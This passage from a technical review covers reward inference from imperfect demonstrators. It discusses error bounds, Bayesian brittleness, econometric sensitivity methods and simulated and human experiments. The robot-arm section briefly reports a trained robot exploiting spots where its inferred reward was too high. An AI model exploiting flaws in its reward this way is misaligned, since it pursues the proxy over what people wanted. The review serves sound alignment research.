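Another way to handle imperfect demonstrators is to assume only a limit on how much reward they lose, without modelling their mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds such demonstrators to an optimal one. Its error bound has one part for the policy and one for the transitions, as in Metelli and colleagues' theorem, and a third for the additional demonstrators.

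The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lets every demonstrator be suboptimal. The learner receives a limit ε_k for each demonstrator k and keeps only the rewards under which that demonstrator loses at most ε_k compared with the best policy. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions. If the limits are true, any weighted mixture of the demonstrators gives a bound on how much the policy that is optimal under the true reward can lose under any reward the learner keeps. The bound is the ℓ1 distance between how often the mixture and that policy visit each state-action pair, plus the mixture's average ε.

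Suppose a person chooses among A, B and C, with a true reward of (1, 0, 0), and picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. They lose 0.01 on average, so ε = 0.01 is correct. The bound is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and A is actually at most 0.0101 below the best option under every reward the learner keeps. The optimality model would have required A and B to be equally good.

A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. It requires that under every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's loss would exceed the declared limit. This condition works best when the limits are tight. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets for which their first bound is arbitrarily small, but a maximum entropy method that sets each demonstrator's noise from ε_k still infers a reward whose optimal policy loses a fixed amount. A method based on ranking the demonstrators can fail in the same way.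 Because these examples were chosen, they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

These guarantees cover any kind of mistake, but they depend heavily on the declared limits. In the example, the learner keeps only rewards under which A is better than B by at most 100ε. If someone declares ε to be 0.005 instead of 0.01, the learner excludes the true reward and infers a gap of at most 0.5 when the true gap is 1. The guarantees also don't ensure that the inferred reward is useful. The learner always keeps the reward (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), under which A is optimal but so is every other option. Kim and colleagues add further steps to avoid such rewards.

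Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the set of rewards compatible with the data. They use that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the purpose. The set can be built by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal, follows the maximum causal entropy model, or falls short of optimal by at most t. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the set, so it covers ambiguity about the reward, but it covers errors in the demonstrator model only to the extent that t allows for them.

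For example, suppose a person always picks A over B, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learner must estimate how much better A is. If the person is optimal, the difference is between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, 0.5. If the person is mistaken and B is better by 0.2, the error of that estimate is 0.7. A learner that allowed for mistakes of up to t = 0.2 would estimate 0.4 and be wrong by at most 0.6.

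## Do Bayesian inference and economic estimation show the same sensitivity?

Bayesian inference is also sensitive to small errors in the model of the demonstrator. A Bayesian learner does better than a maximum-likelihood learner with a handful of observations, but given plenty of data it converges on the same wrong reward with high confidence. Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices face the same problem. They can compute the whole range of preferences that fit the choices under any model close to the assumed one.

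### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rewards. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood of the observed behaviour under that reward, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir applied this method to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007.

In the earlier example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1 and has a favourite setting θ. A maximum-likelihood learner that sees the single setting 0.99 infers θ = 1. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior gets a posterior mean of only 0.57, because the setting is just 2.7 times as likely under θ = 1 as under θ = 0. The narrow spike that made the maximum-likelihood answer so wrong doesn't affect the Bayesian answer, because it changed the behaviour only of people with θ exactly 0, and a uniform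 prior gives any single value of θ probability zero.

This advantage disappears as data accumulate. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) cites the standard result that, when the model is wrong and regularity conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the parameters whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true behaviour. Maximum likelihood picks the same parameters, so the earlier guarantees and failures apply to both methods.

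For the person who values A at 8 more than B and chooses at random 1% of the time, a typical posterior after 10,000 choices has a mean of about 5.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The true gap of 8 has a likelihood about 10^42 times lower than the inferred gap. The width of the posterior reflects uncertainty from limited data or an ambiguous reward, but not from a possibly wrong model of the demonstrator, unless the learner's prior also includes other models.

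### Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

Owhadi and colleagues show that a tiny model error can also overturn a Bayesian conclusion. They call this brittleness. They measure the error by total variation, or by a weaker distance that also tolerates small shifts in the outcomes. Outcomes are continuous, and the learner knows each one only to within some distance δ.

Their theorem covers almost any model of this kind. However small the permitted model error is, if δ is small enough, some models within that error move the posterior estimate to the top of the range that the prior allows, and others move it to the bottom. The required δ doesn't depend on the number of observations.

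In one example, a learner wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single measurement of 0.5. A parameter θ, with a uniform prior, controls whether the probability is concentrated near 0 or near 1. Under the assumed model, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The perturbed model has a narrow gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower for every θ below 0.999. If the measurement is precise enough to lie entirely inside the gap, values of θ above 0.999 receive about 99.9% of the posterior probability, and the estimated mean is close to 1. If the density in the gap is instead lowered for all but the lowest values of θ, the estimate is close to 0.

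A gap of width 0.001 changes the model by less than 0.001 in total variation. The KL divergence is at most 0.015 in either direction, so the measure that Hong and colleagues use doesn't exclude such gaps either.

The gap construction can mislead a Bayesian learner because it lowers the density of the observed actions under nearly all rewards but one, whereas the spike construction raises the density under that one. Suppose that people with θ above 0.05 almost never choose dial settings in an interval of width 0.0001 around 0.99, and otherwise follow the assumed model. The total variation distance between the true and assumed models is then at most 0.00016. After seeing the setting 0.99, a learner with the true model would be nearly certain that θ is below 0.05, while a learner with the assumed model would have a posterior mean of 0.57 for θ.

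Someone has to design the gap after seeing the data, and the perturbed model makes those data very unlikely. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case sensitivity analysis always adapts to the data. They also show that excluding models under which the data are unlikely helps less than one might expect. In a second example, a learner estimates the chance that an outcome exceeds 0.75, and the estimate before seeing any data is at most 0.5. Every candidate distribution must give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. With very precise measurements, the highest possible posterior estimate is then

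α² / (1 + α²)

This is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. With α = 1 the estimate can't move, but the learner also can't learn anything from the data. If the tolerance is instead a factor γ for each of n observations, γ^(2n) replaces α². Even a tolerance of 1% per observation allows an estimate of 0.88 after 100 observations. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic.

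That conclusion is too pessimistic for a reward learner with a definite model, because evidence accumulates along with the errors. Suppose the assumed log-probabilities are off by at most 0.01 for every action and reward. The log-odds between two rewards can then be wrong by up to 0.02 per choice, but a person who values A at 1 more than B provides about 0.11 per choice in favour of that gap over indifference, so the learner still reaches the right answer. The errors can change the answer only between rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour, which is the separation condition again.

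Owhadi and colleagues also discuss a less demanding test, based on how often two posteriors would differ on data generated by some admissible distribution. A Bayesian learner can pass it if the model is right, the parameter set is closed and bounded, and the prior gives weight to every part of that set. If the model is misspecified, they expect failures in proportion to the misspecification. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) notes that the problem isn't peculiar to Bayesian methods. It does require continuous outcomes, and Owhadi and colleagues find Bayesian inference robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

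### When the posterior is stable

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, reaches a positive result by measuring the model error differently. Write exp(−Φ(θ)) for the likelihood of the observed data under θ, scaled so that the best-fitting θ has likelihood 1. Let Φ̃ be the corresponding function for another model, scaled in the same way, and let Z be the average of exp(−Φ(θ)) over the prior. Then

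TV(posterior, other posterior) ≤ (1/Z) · E_prior |Φ(θ) − Φ̃(θ)|

Sprungk proves similar bounds for other distances between posteriors, including KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

This doesn't contradict the brittleness theorem. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models at each θ, averaging over all possible data, whereas Sprungk compares them at the observed data, averaging over θ. A narrow gap is a tiny error on the first measure but a huge one on the second, because it raises Φ by about 21 for almost every θ. A spike at a single θ adds no error on the second measure, which is consistent with the spike not affecting the dial posterior.

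Z is small when only a small part of the prior fits the data well, so the constant 1/Z grows as the data become more informative. Sprungk argues that this growing sensitivity is real. The narrower the posterior, the smaller the shift that stops it overlapping with its old position. For example, suppose the dial has no end stops, the learner assumes settings with mean θ and variance 1, and the person always aims 0.01 too high. With a flat prior, the learner's posterior compares as follows with that of a learner who knows about the bias.

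| Observations | Standard deviation of each posterior | Distance between their means | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

By the last row the posteriors barely overlap, but the inferred favourite setting is still off by only 0.01. The growing total variation matters mainly to someone who uses the width of the posterior as a safety margin.

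Sprungk describes these bounds as more qualitative than quantitative, and they can be very loose. In the first row, with a uniform prior between −3 and 3 and a true θ of 0, the bound is about 36, although total variation can't exceed 1. The average over the prior includes large errors at values of θ that the data have already ruled out.

The bound is sharper if the error in the log-likelihood is at most η for every reward. The posterior odds of any set of rewards then change by at most a factor of e^(2η), so the total variation distance between the posteriors is at most tanh(η/2), whatever Z is. For example, in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with finitely many actions, if every action has a probability of at least 0.1 and the policies differ by at most 0.001 in total variation, the error in the log-likelihood is at most 0.01 per choice. The bound on the distance between the posteriors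 is then 0.05 after 10 choices, 0.46 after 100 and nearly 1 after 1,000.

### The same model in economics

Economists have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices. In the standard model, which Rust introduced in 1987, a person in state s chooses the action with the highest sum of its reward, its discounted future value and a random shock that the person sees but the economist doesn't. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1, this is the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1. Economists interpret it differently, attributing surprising choices to reasons they can't see rather than to mistakes. The predicted behaviour is identical, so results about errors in one model apply to the other.

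Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, propose a measure of how small violations of a model's assumptions shift its estimates. It applies to methods that choose θ so that a list of averages g(θ), which should be zero at the true parameters, comes as close to zero as possible. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to θ, and W the weights that the method gives to the averages. If a model error makes the expected averages ḡ instead of zero at the true parameters, the estimate shifts by approximately

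Λḡ, where Λ = −(GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀW

For maximum likelihood, g is the average score and Λ is the inverse of the curvature, so this is a linear version of the earlier score-based estimate. Λ takes almost no computation, so an economist can publish it alongside the results, and readers who suspect a particular bias can work out its effect themselves.

The approximation is accurate only for small shifts. If the curvature is taken at the inferred gap, the approximation predicts an error of 0.22 for the person who chooses at random 1% of the time and has a true gap of 4. The actual error is 0.24. At a true gap of 8, it predicts 0.94, but the actual error is 2.77.

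Bugni and Ura (2016), in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Problems under Local Misspecification*, study model errors that shrink as the sample grows, so that they stay comparable in size to sampling errors. If the model error shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, it dominates and the estimates converge more slowly than usual. A fixed bias does not shrink, so it exceeds the sampling error once the sample is large enough. For the inattentive person, this happens after about 37,000 choices when the true gap is 1 and after about 760 when it is 4.

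Bugni and Ura consider methods that alternate between estimating the preferences and updating the predicted choice probabilities. In large samples, running more rounds doesn't change the effect of the model error on the estimates.

### Every model within a given distance

Christensen and Connault (2023) point out in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* that economists usually assume Gumbel shocks for convenience, and that theory gives little guidance on the right distribution. Choices alone generally can't reveal it either. Their method considers every shock distribution within a divergence δ of the assumed one, rather than relying on a small-error approximation. For each, it keeps the preferences that reproduce the observed choice probabilities and satisfy the Bellman equation. It then reports the lowest and highest values of the quantity the economist wants to estimate.

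There are infinitely many such distributions, but for any given preferences the search reduces to a convex optimisation problem. This problem has two more unknowns than the number of conditions the model must satisfy.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Christensen and Connault apply the method to Rust's data on a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and replacement has a fixed cost. They ask how much the manager would gain if maintenance costs fell by 10%. They use a divergence that is never smaller than the KL divergence, and they hold the mean and variance of the shocks fixed.

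| | Gumbel shocks | At the lowest gain, δ = 0.01 | At the highest gain, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the cost reduction | about 73 | 44.6 | 105.4 |
| Maintenance cost parameter | 2.29 | 1.40 | 3.31 |
| Replacement cost | 10.21 | 7.34 | 13.40 |

When plotted, the shock distributions behind the two extremes look almost identical to the assumed Gumbel distribution. With the extreme cost parameters put back into the Gumbel model, every choice probability stays within 0.014 of its estimated value. Yet the inferred maintenance cost can be about 40% lower or higher than under Gumbel shocks.

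Much of this difference is in scale. The ratio of replacement cost to maintenance cost is 4.4 under Gumbel shocks and 5.2 and 4.1 at the extremes, so the trade-off between the two costs changes far less than their sizes. The STARC distance is largely insensitive to errors of this kind. The error becomes more serious at δ = 0.1, where the ratio at the lower extreme is 11.7.

For small δ, the width of the range grows with √δ, just as Hong and colleagues' upper bound on the reward error grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

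Christensen and Connault's other application concerns how much American women gained in the marriage market from finishing college. An earlier study found that this gain went from negative to positive over several decades. At δ = 0.01, the range of possible gains includes both positive and negative values throughout the period. The uncertainty comes mainly from inferring the preferences. When Christensen and Connault hold the preferences at their original estimates and vary only the shocks, even very large values of δ give a range only about as wide as the full range at δ = 0.01. Assuming a certain symmetry between the shocks for different types of spouse narrows the full range by about two-thirds at small δ. With this assumption, the results at δ = 0.01 support the earlier finding that the gain rose.

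### What carries over to reward inference

The same kind of calculation is easy for a single choice between two options. If a person picks A with frequency p, the learner keeps every gap θ for which the KL divergence from p to the predicted frequency σ(θ) is at most δ. Setting δ = 0.001 gives the following ranges.

| Frequency of A | Gap under the assumed model | Gaps that fit some model within δ |
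|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 98.2% | 4 | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| 99.97% | 8 | 6.3 to 12.0 |

The learner doesn't need to know the true reward to compute these ranges, which makes them more practical than a bound that depends on the model error at θ*. The data can't determine δ, so someone still has to choose it. Christensen and Connault suggest plotting the worst-case distributions and checking how far they would move the choice probabilities to judge whether a given δ is plausible.

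Their neighbourhoods cover only errors in the distribution of the shocks, and that distribution is the same in every state. In the bus example they also assume that the transition probabilities and the discount factor, 0.9999, are correct. A person who is more careful at home than at work, or who plans with the wrong transition probabilities, can fall outside the neighbourhood whatever the value of δ. Using the method for reward learning would require extending it to cover the errors that Skalse and Abate find most damaging.

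The method also gives wide ranges when the reward is flexible. The bus model has only two cost parameters to explain choice probabilities at 71 mileage levels. But the marriage model has as many preference parameters as independent choice probabilities, so some preferences fit exactly under any shock distribution, and Christensen and Connault had to restrict the shocks to narrow the range. A reward with a separate number for every state and action leaves at least as much freedom. Larger models are also harder to handle, since the bus model already needs 255 conditions with two actions and 90 mileage levels.

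## How large are the errors in experiments?

In most experiments, the reward error grew gradually as the model of the demonstrator got worse. The largest errors came from large mistakes in the model, such as treating a noisy person as a perfect planner. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators whose biases researchers chose because people have similar ones. The researchers did not search for the bias of a given size that would cause the largest reward error.

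### Mazes with one unknown number

Hong and colleagues first tested their theory on three mazes of 8 by 4 squares. The demonstrator can head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a closer "waypoint" worth 1, whose position differs between the mazes. Lava squares trap the demonstrator and give no reward. The demonstrator can move in four directions or stay still, but 30% of the time they move in a different direction from the one they chose.

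The learner knows everything except θ, the value of the goal, and tries 64 values of θ between 1 and 4. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, knows the true chance of slipping, and has a discount factor of 0.98.

Each demonstrator had one of two biases. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others had too low a discount factor and settled for the waypoint. Hong and colleagues increased each bias from zero and, at each level, measured the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies and the squared error in θ. They calculated exactly how often the demonstrator visits each square, so the results contain no sampling error.

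The paper presents the results as graphs. Small divergences came with small reward errors in all three mazes, and Hong and colleagues describe the relation as "sub-linear", meaning that the reward error grows less than in proportion to the divergence. In one maze, both the reward error and the divergence rose especially fast as the demonstrator's beliefs about slipping became less accurate, so the divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the error in those beliefs did.

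### Lunar Lander

The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ is the pad's horizontal position, from 0 at one edge of the screen to 1 at the other. The learner tries 32 values of θ. Its model of the demonstrator is a neural network trained to land well wherever the pad is. Hong and colleagues averaged the results over ten datasets of 10,000 observations each.

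In one version, the demonstrators were networks trained with the wrong engine power. Networks trained with too high a power used the engine too little and came down short of the pad. In another version, the demonstrators were partly trained networks, meant to imitate people still learning the game. In both versions, reward error again grew sub-linearly with divergence.

A half-trained network represents a learner at only one point in training, because it doesn't improve while the other system observes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people also assume that behaviour stays fixed. The paper instead studies reward inference from a demonstrator who is learning.

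Finally, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people, including members of their own laboratory. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. The researchers trained one network to imitate all ten players and used it as the true demonstrator. The learner's model chose each action from this human network with probability α and from the skilled network otherwise. As α rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The two also changed together when the learner kept the skilled model and the demonstrator shifted gradually from skilled to human play.

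This experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing real people, but it pools ten players into one, which hides any differences between them. To infer θ, the learner needs to know how people would play for every possible position of the pad. The paper doesn't explain how the imitation network predicts play for positions the players never saw.

### What the curves can show

Some of these results were bound to occur. In these tasks, the data are plentiful and only one θ fits best under the correct model, so the inferred θ must approach the true one as a bias shrinks smoothly to zero. The experiments therefore add information only about how fast the error grows with the bias.

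A sub-linear relation doesn't confirm the theorem's linear bound on the squared error. For example, if the squared error grew with the square root of the divergence, the relation would be sub-linear but would exceed any straight line through the origin when the divergence was small enough. A direct test would compare the measured errors with 2/c times the divergence, but the paper doesn't report c for any task.

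The limits on θ can also flatten the curves. A person who underestimates slipping seems to value the goal at more than 3. The learner can't infer more than 4, so the squared error from overestimating the goal never exceeds 1, however strong the bias. A short-sighted person makes the goal look less valuable, and there the squared error can't exceed 4. The 64 candidate values are about 0.05 apart, so a bias that should shift θ by less than about 0.02 may produce no measured error.

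### Typical errors and the worst case

The maze experiments include the two mistakes that Skalse and Abate find most dangerous, a wrong transition model and a wrong discount factor. The experiments don't contradict Skalse and Abate's negative results, which depend on huge gains and losses that nearly cancel. The learner in the mazes can't infer such gains and losses because only one payoff is unknown.

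They also leave out the narrow spikes that the instability theorem relies on, since the mazes have only five actions and the Lunar Lander networks produce smooth distributions over actions. The gradual move towards human play restricts the errors even more. If the learner's model includes human play with probability α, no action can be more than 1/α times as likely as the model predicts. The spike in the earlier dial example made one setting 3.4 times as likely as predicted, which is impossible once α is above about 0.3.

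A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that typical errors can be much smaller than worst-case ones. For a small KL divergence K, the largest possible shift in θ is about √(2K/h), where h is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the true θ. To cause a shift this large, a demonstrator must change the probability of each action in proportion to how strongly that action counts as evidence about θ. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out. An 8-by-4 maze with five actions has at most 32 × 4 = 128 free probabilities, so a random deviation typically shifts θ by about 1/√128, or 9%, of the largest possible shift.

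But human biases aren't random. Someone who underestimates the risk of slipping behaves much like someone who values the goal more, which may be close to the most damaging deviation. The biases Hong and colleagues studied could therefore be much more damaging than random ones, but the paper doesn't report how close they come to the maximum damage.

### The wrong kind of bias

Larger model errors can make the inferred reward much less accurate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational demonstrator. One was noisy, one was optimistic, and one was overconfident about controlling chance events. Three were short-sighted in different ways. Of the other two, one distorted the size of gains and losses, and one cared too much about the best moment of an experience.

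One set of tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. The learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates from up to 30 observed actions. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score log 64, or 4.16.

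When the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator was irrational, the type of irrationality made only a modest difference to its scores. When it instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10, its scores fell by much more than that difference, and it could do worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour.

A score worse than 4.16 means that the learner has become confident in the wrong reward, but a machine acting on that reward wouldn't necessarily do worse. Three states have unknown rewards, each with four possible values, and every other reward is zero, so some of the 64 candidates differ only in scale. Confusing two of these gives a bad log loss but doesn't make the machine act any worse.

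Chan and colleagues illustrate a more serious confusion with a 5×5 grid that has a hole and two rewards, one near the top and one near the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the top reward from the start, so they walk to the bottom one. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, though it may be far smaller. The error in the model isn't small here, since the person ignores everything more than four steps away.

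The paper's results for more accurate models are more encouraging. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of irrationality but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that assumed a low discount factor when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate models lead to more accurate inferred rewards, but the paper does not guarantee an improvement in every case.

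### When irrationality helps

Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour if the learner has the right model of the demonstrator. In the random problems, every type of irrationality except the distortion of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

A similar effect appeared in a simulated driving task, where a car merges into a lane between two others. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way whatever their preferred speed. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, and merges otherwise. The learner knew how far ahead the driver planned.

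| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Cosine similarity of inferred and true rewards | Score of a car using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

The first column of results comes from a Bayesian learner choosing among four rewards, so guessing would score 25%. The other two columns come from a maximum-likelihood method and are scored from 0, for driving straight ahead at constant speed, to 1, for the best possible drive. That method started its search from the true reward, which probably inflated its results.

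In the last row, the inferred and true parameters point about 70 degrees apart, yet a car using the inferred reward still scores 0.86. The most accurate reward also doesn't produce the highest-scoring drive.

Some noise in the demonstrator's behaviour makes the reward easier to infer, but too much makes it harder. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tested reward inference in random three-player games with 343 states. Inference was difficult when the players were nearly random and when they were nearly deterministic. One of the paper's methods performed steadily for β between 0.05 and 0.5.

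### Learning the bias from data

Since assuming the wrong bias can cause such large errors, a learner could try to discover the bias instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using 14×14 mazes with seven rewards. They simulated 12 demonstrators: one optimal, five biased and a noisy version of each. They scored each method by the true reward a machine would get from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

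In their main method, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, using 7,000 mazes with known rewards. They then worked backwards through this network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner. They also tried an exact planning algorithm suited to near-optimal demonstrators.

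| Demonstrator | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming Boltzmann rationality | Network that learned the bias | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
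| Noisy and underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Ignoring a bias in planning often made little difference to the reward recovered. The exact planner recovered 97.5% of the reward from an overconfident demonstrator despite having the wrong model. Shah and colleagues suggest that results like this occur because a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square shows the learner where it is, which is nearly all the learner needs in these mazes. Ignoring noise greatly reduced the reward recovered from some demonstrators but not from others. The exact planner recovered 8.7% from the noisy overconfident demonstrator and 92.1% from the noisy underconfident one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

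Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an imperfect neural planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for noiseless demonstrators, from whom the exact planner recovers 96% on average. Across all 12 demonstrators, however, the network that learned the bias recovers about 18 percentage points more than the exact planner.

They also tried learning the bias and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This recovered 86.4% of the reward on average if the network first learned to plan optimally, but only 2.6% if it did not, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about unknown planners. The network without this starting point still predicted behaviour well. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions in mazes with the same rewards but new walls. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although it recovered 98.1%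 of the reward from the same demonstrator. Many squares have several equally good moves, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, but the comparison still shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that the inferred reward is accurate.

### Learning rewards without a model

Schwarzer and colleagues omit the planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a neural network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is known. When they reran Shah and colleagues' test, their method did at least as well for every demonstrator as the network that learned the bias, and it came close to the maximum reward.

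They then used simulated robot arms to test demonstrations that no standard model would handle. In the hardest case, the arm circles a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The next table shows the results of training a new robot on the inferred reward. A score of 1 means the arm or object is at the goal, and 0 means it is no closer than at the start.

| Training data | Reaching for a point | Picking up and placing an object |
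|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward given | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81 on the reaching task because they copied movements that led away from the goal. Supervised Reward Inference learned to place objects from gestures that only pointed towards the goal, scoring 0.82.

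Consistent mistakes did less harm than random ones. If the arm always reaches for the wrong place in the same way, each goal still produces a different movement, so the network can learn to reverse the mistake. Random movements destroy some of the information about the goal. The need for different goals to produce different movements is the separation condition from the theory, applied here to a mapping that the learner estimates from data.

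The experiments also show how much damage a small error in the reward can do. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the new robot might go, the robot sometimes found places where the inferred reward was too high and stayed there. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained a network to predict the goal's position instead of the reward, and used a ready-made controller to reach it. With only 80 training tasks, this method scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for placing objects. They attribute the difference between predicting the goal and predicting the reward to slight imperfections in the reward, which can drastically change which policy is best.

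The method assumes that people will behave as they did in the training examples, in place of a model of how people behave. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, if this assumption is true, the method does as well as any method could, given enough data and some technical conditions. Their tests always draw the training and test behaviour from the same source, so they don't measure what happens if people later behave slightly differently.

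### People and language models

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Researchers who ask people what they want have to interpret the answers and may make the same mistakes as the learner. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that models from cognitive science could be a benchmark for testing learned rewards under different assumptions.

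Another approach is to give people a reward function and see how they use it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips from a driving game and asked which they preferred. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. A learner might assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, or the clip with better decisions. These assumptions can conflict, for example when a driver makes a detour to collect a coin and the extra moves subtract more than the coin adds.

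Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the learner's model rather than change the model to fit people. Participants' answers matched the intended model closely when they were shown each clip's total reward or the quality of its decisions, or were trained to judge clips that way. Of these two methods, only training is practical, because calculating the figures requires already knowing the reward. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to apply their training to a new game no longer followed one of the models, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. These results suggest that the gap between model and person depends partly on how researchers ask for judgements.

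*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the learner instead. Earlier methods vary the assumed rationality β with the type of feedback or the person giving it. This method varies β with the content of each response that people judge, because some responses are more likely to trigger a bias.

Language models can also be demonstrators. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9×9 maze with a key and a locked door. From 3,194 decisions, they inferred how much the model valued each state, assuming it chose among the four possible moves by a softmax with β = 1. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of new moves when the model reasoned first. When it had to answer immediately, they predicted 29.2%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

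The same method worked substantially better on moves from a perfect planner, so the maze itself isn't the problem. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the language model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. A learner that treats every move as a noisy attempt to reach a valued state could easily misread such behaviour. But the researchers can't measure how wrong the inferred values are, because they know only the task they set, not what the model values.
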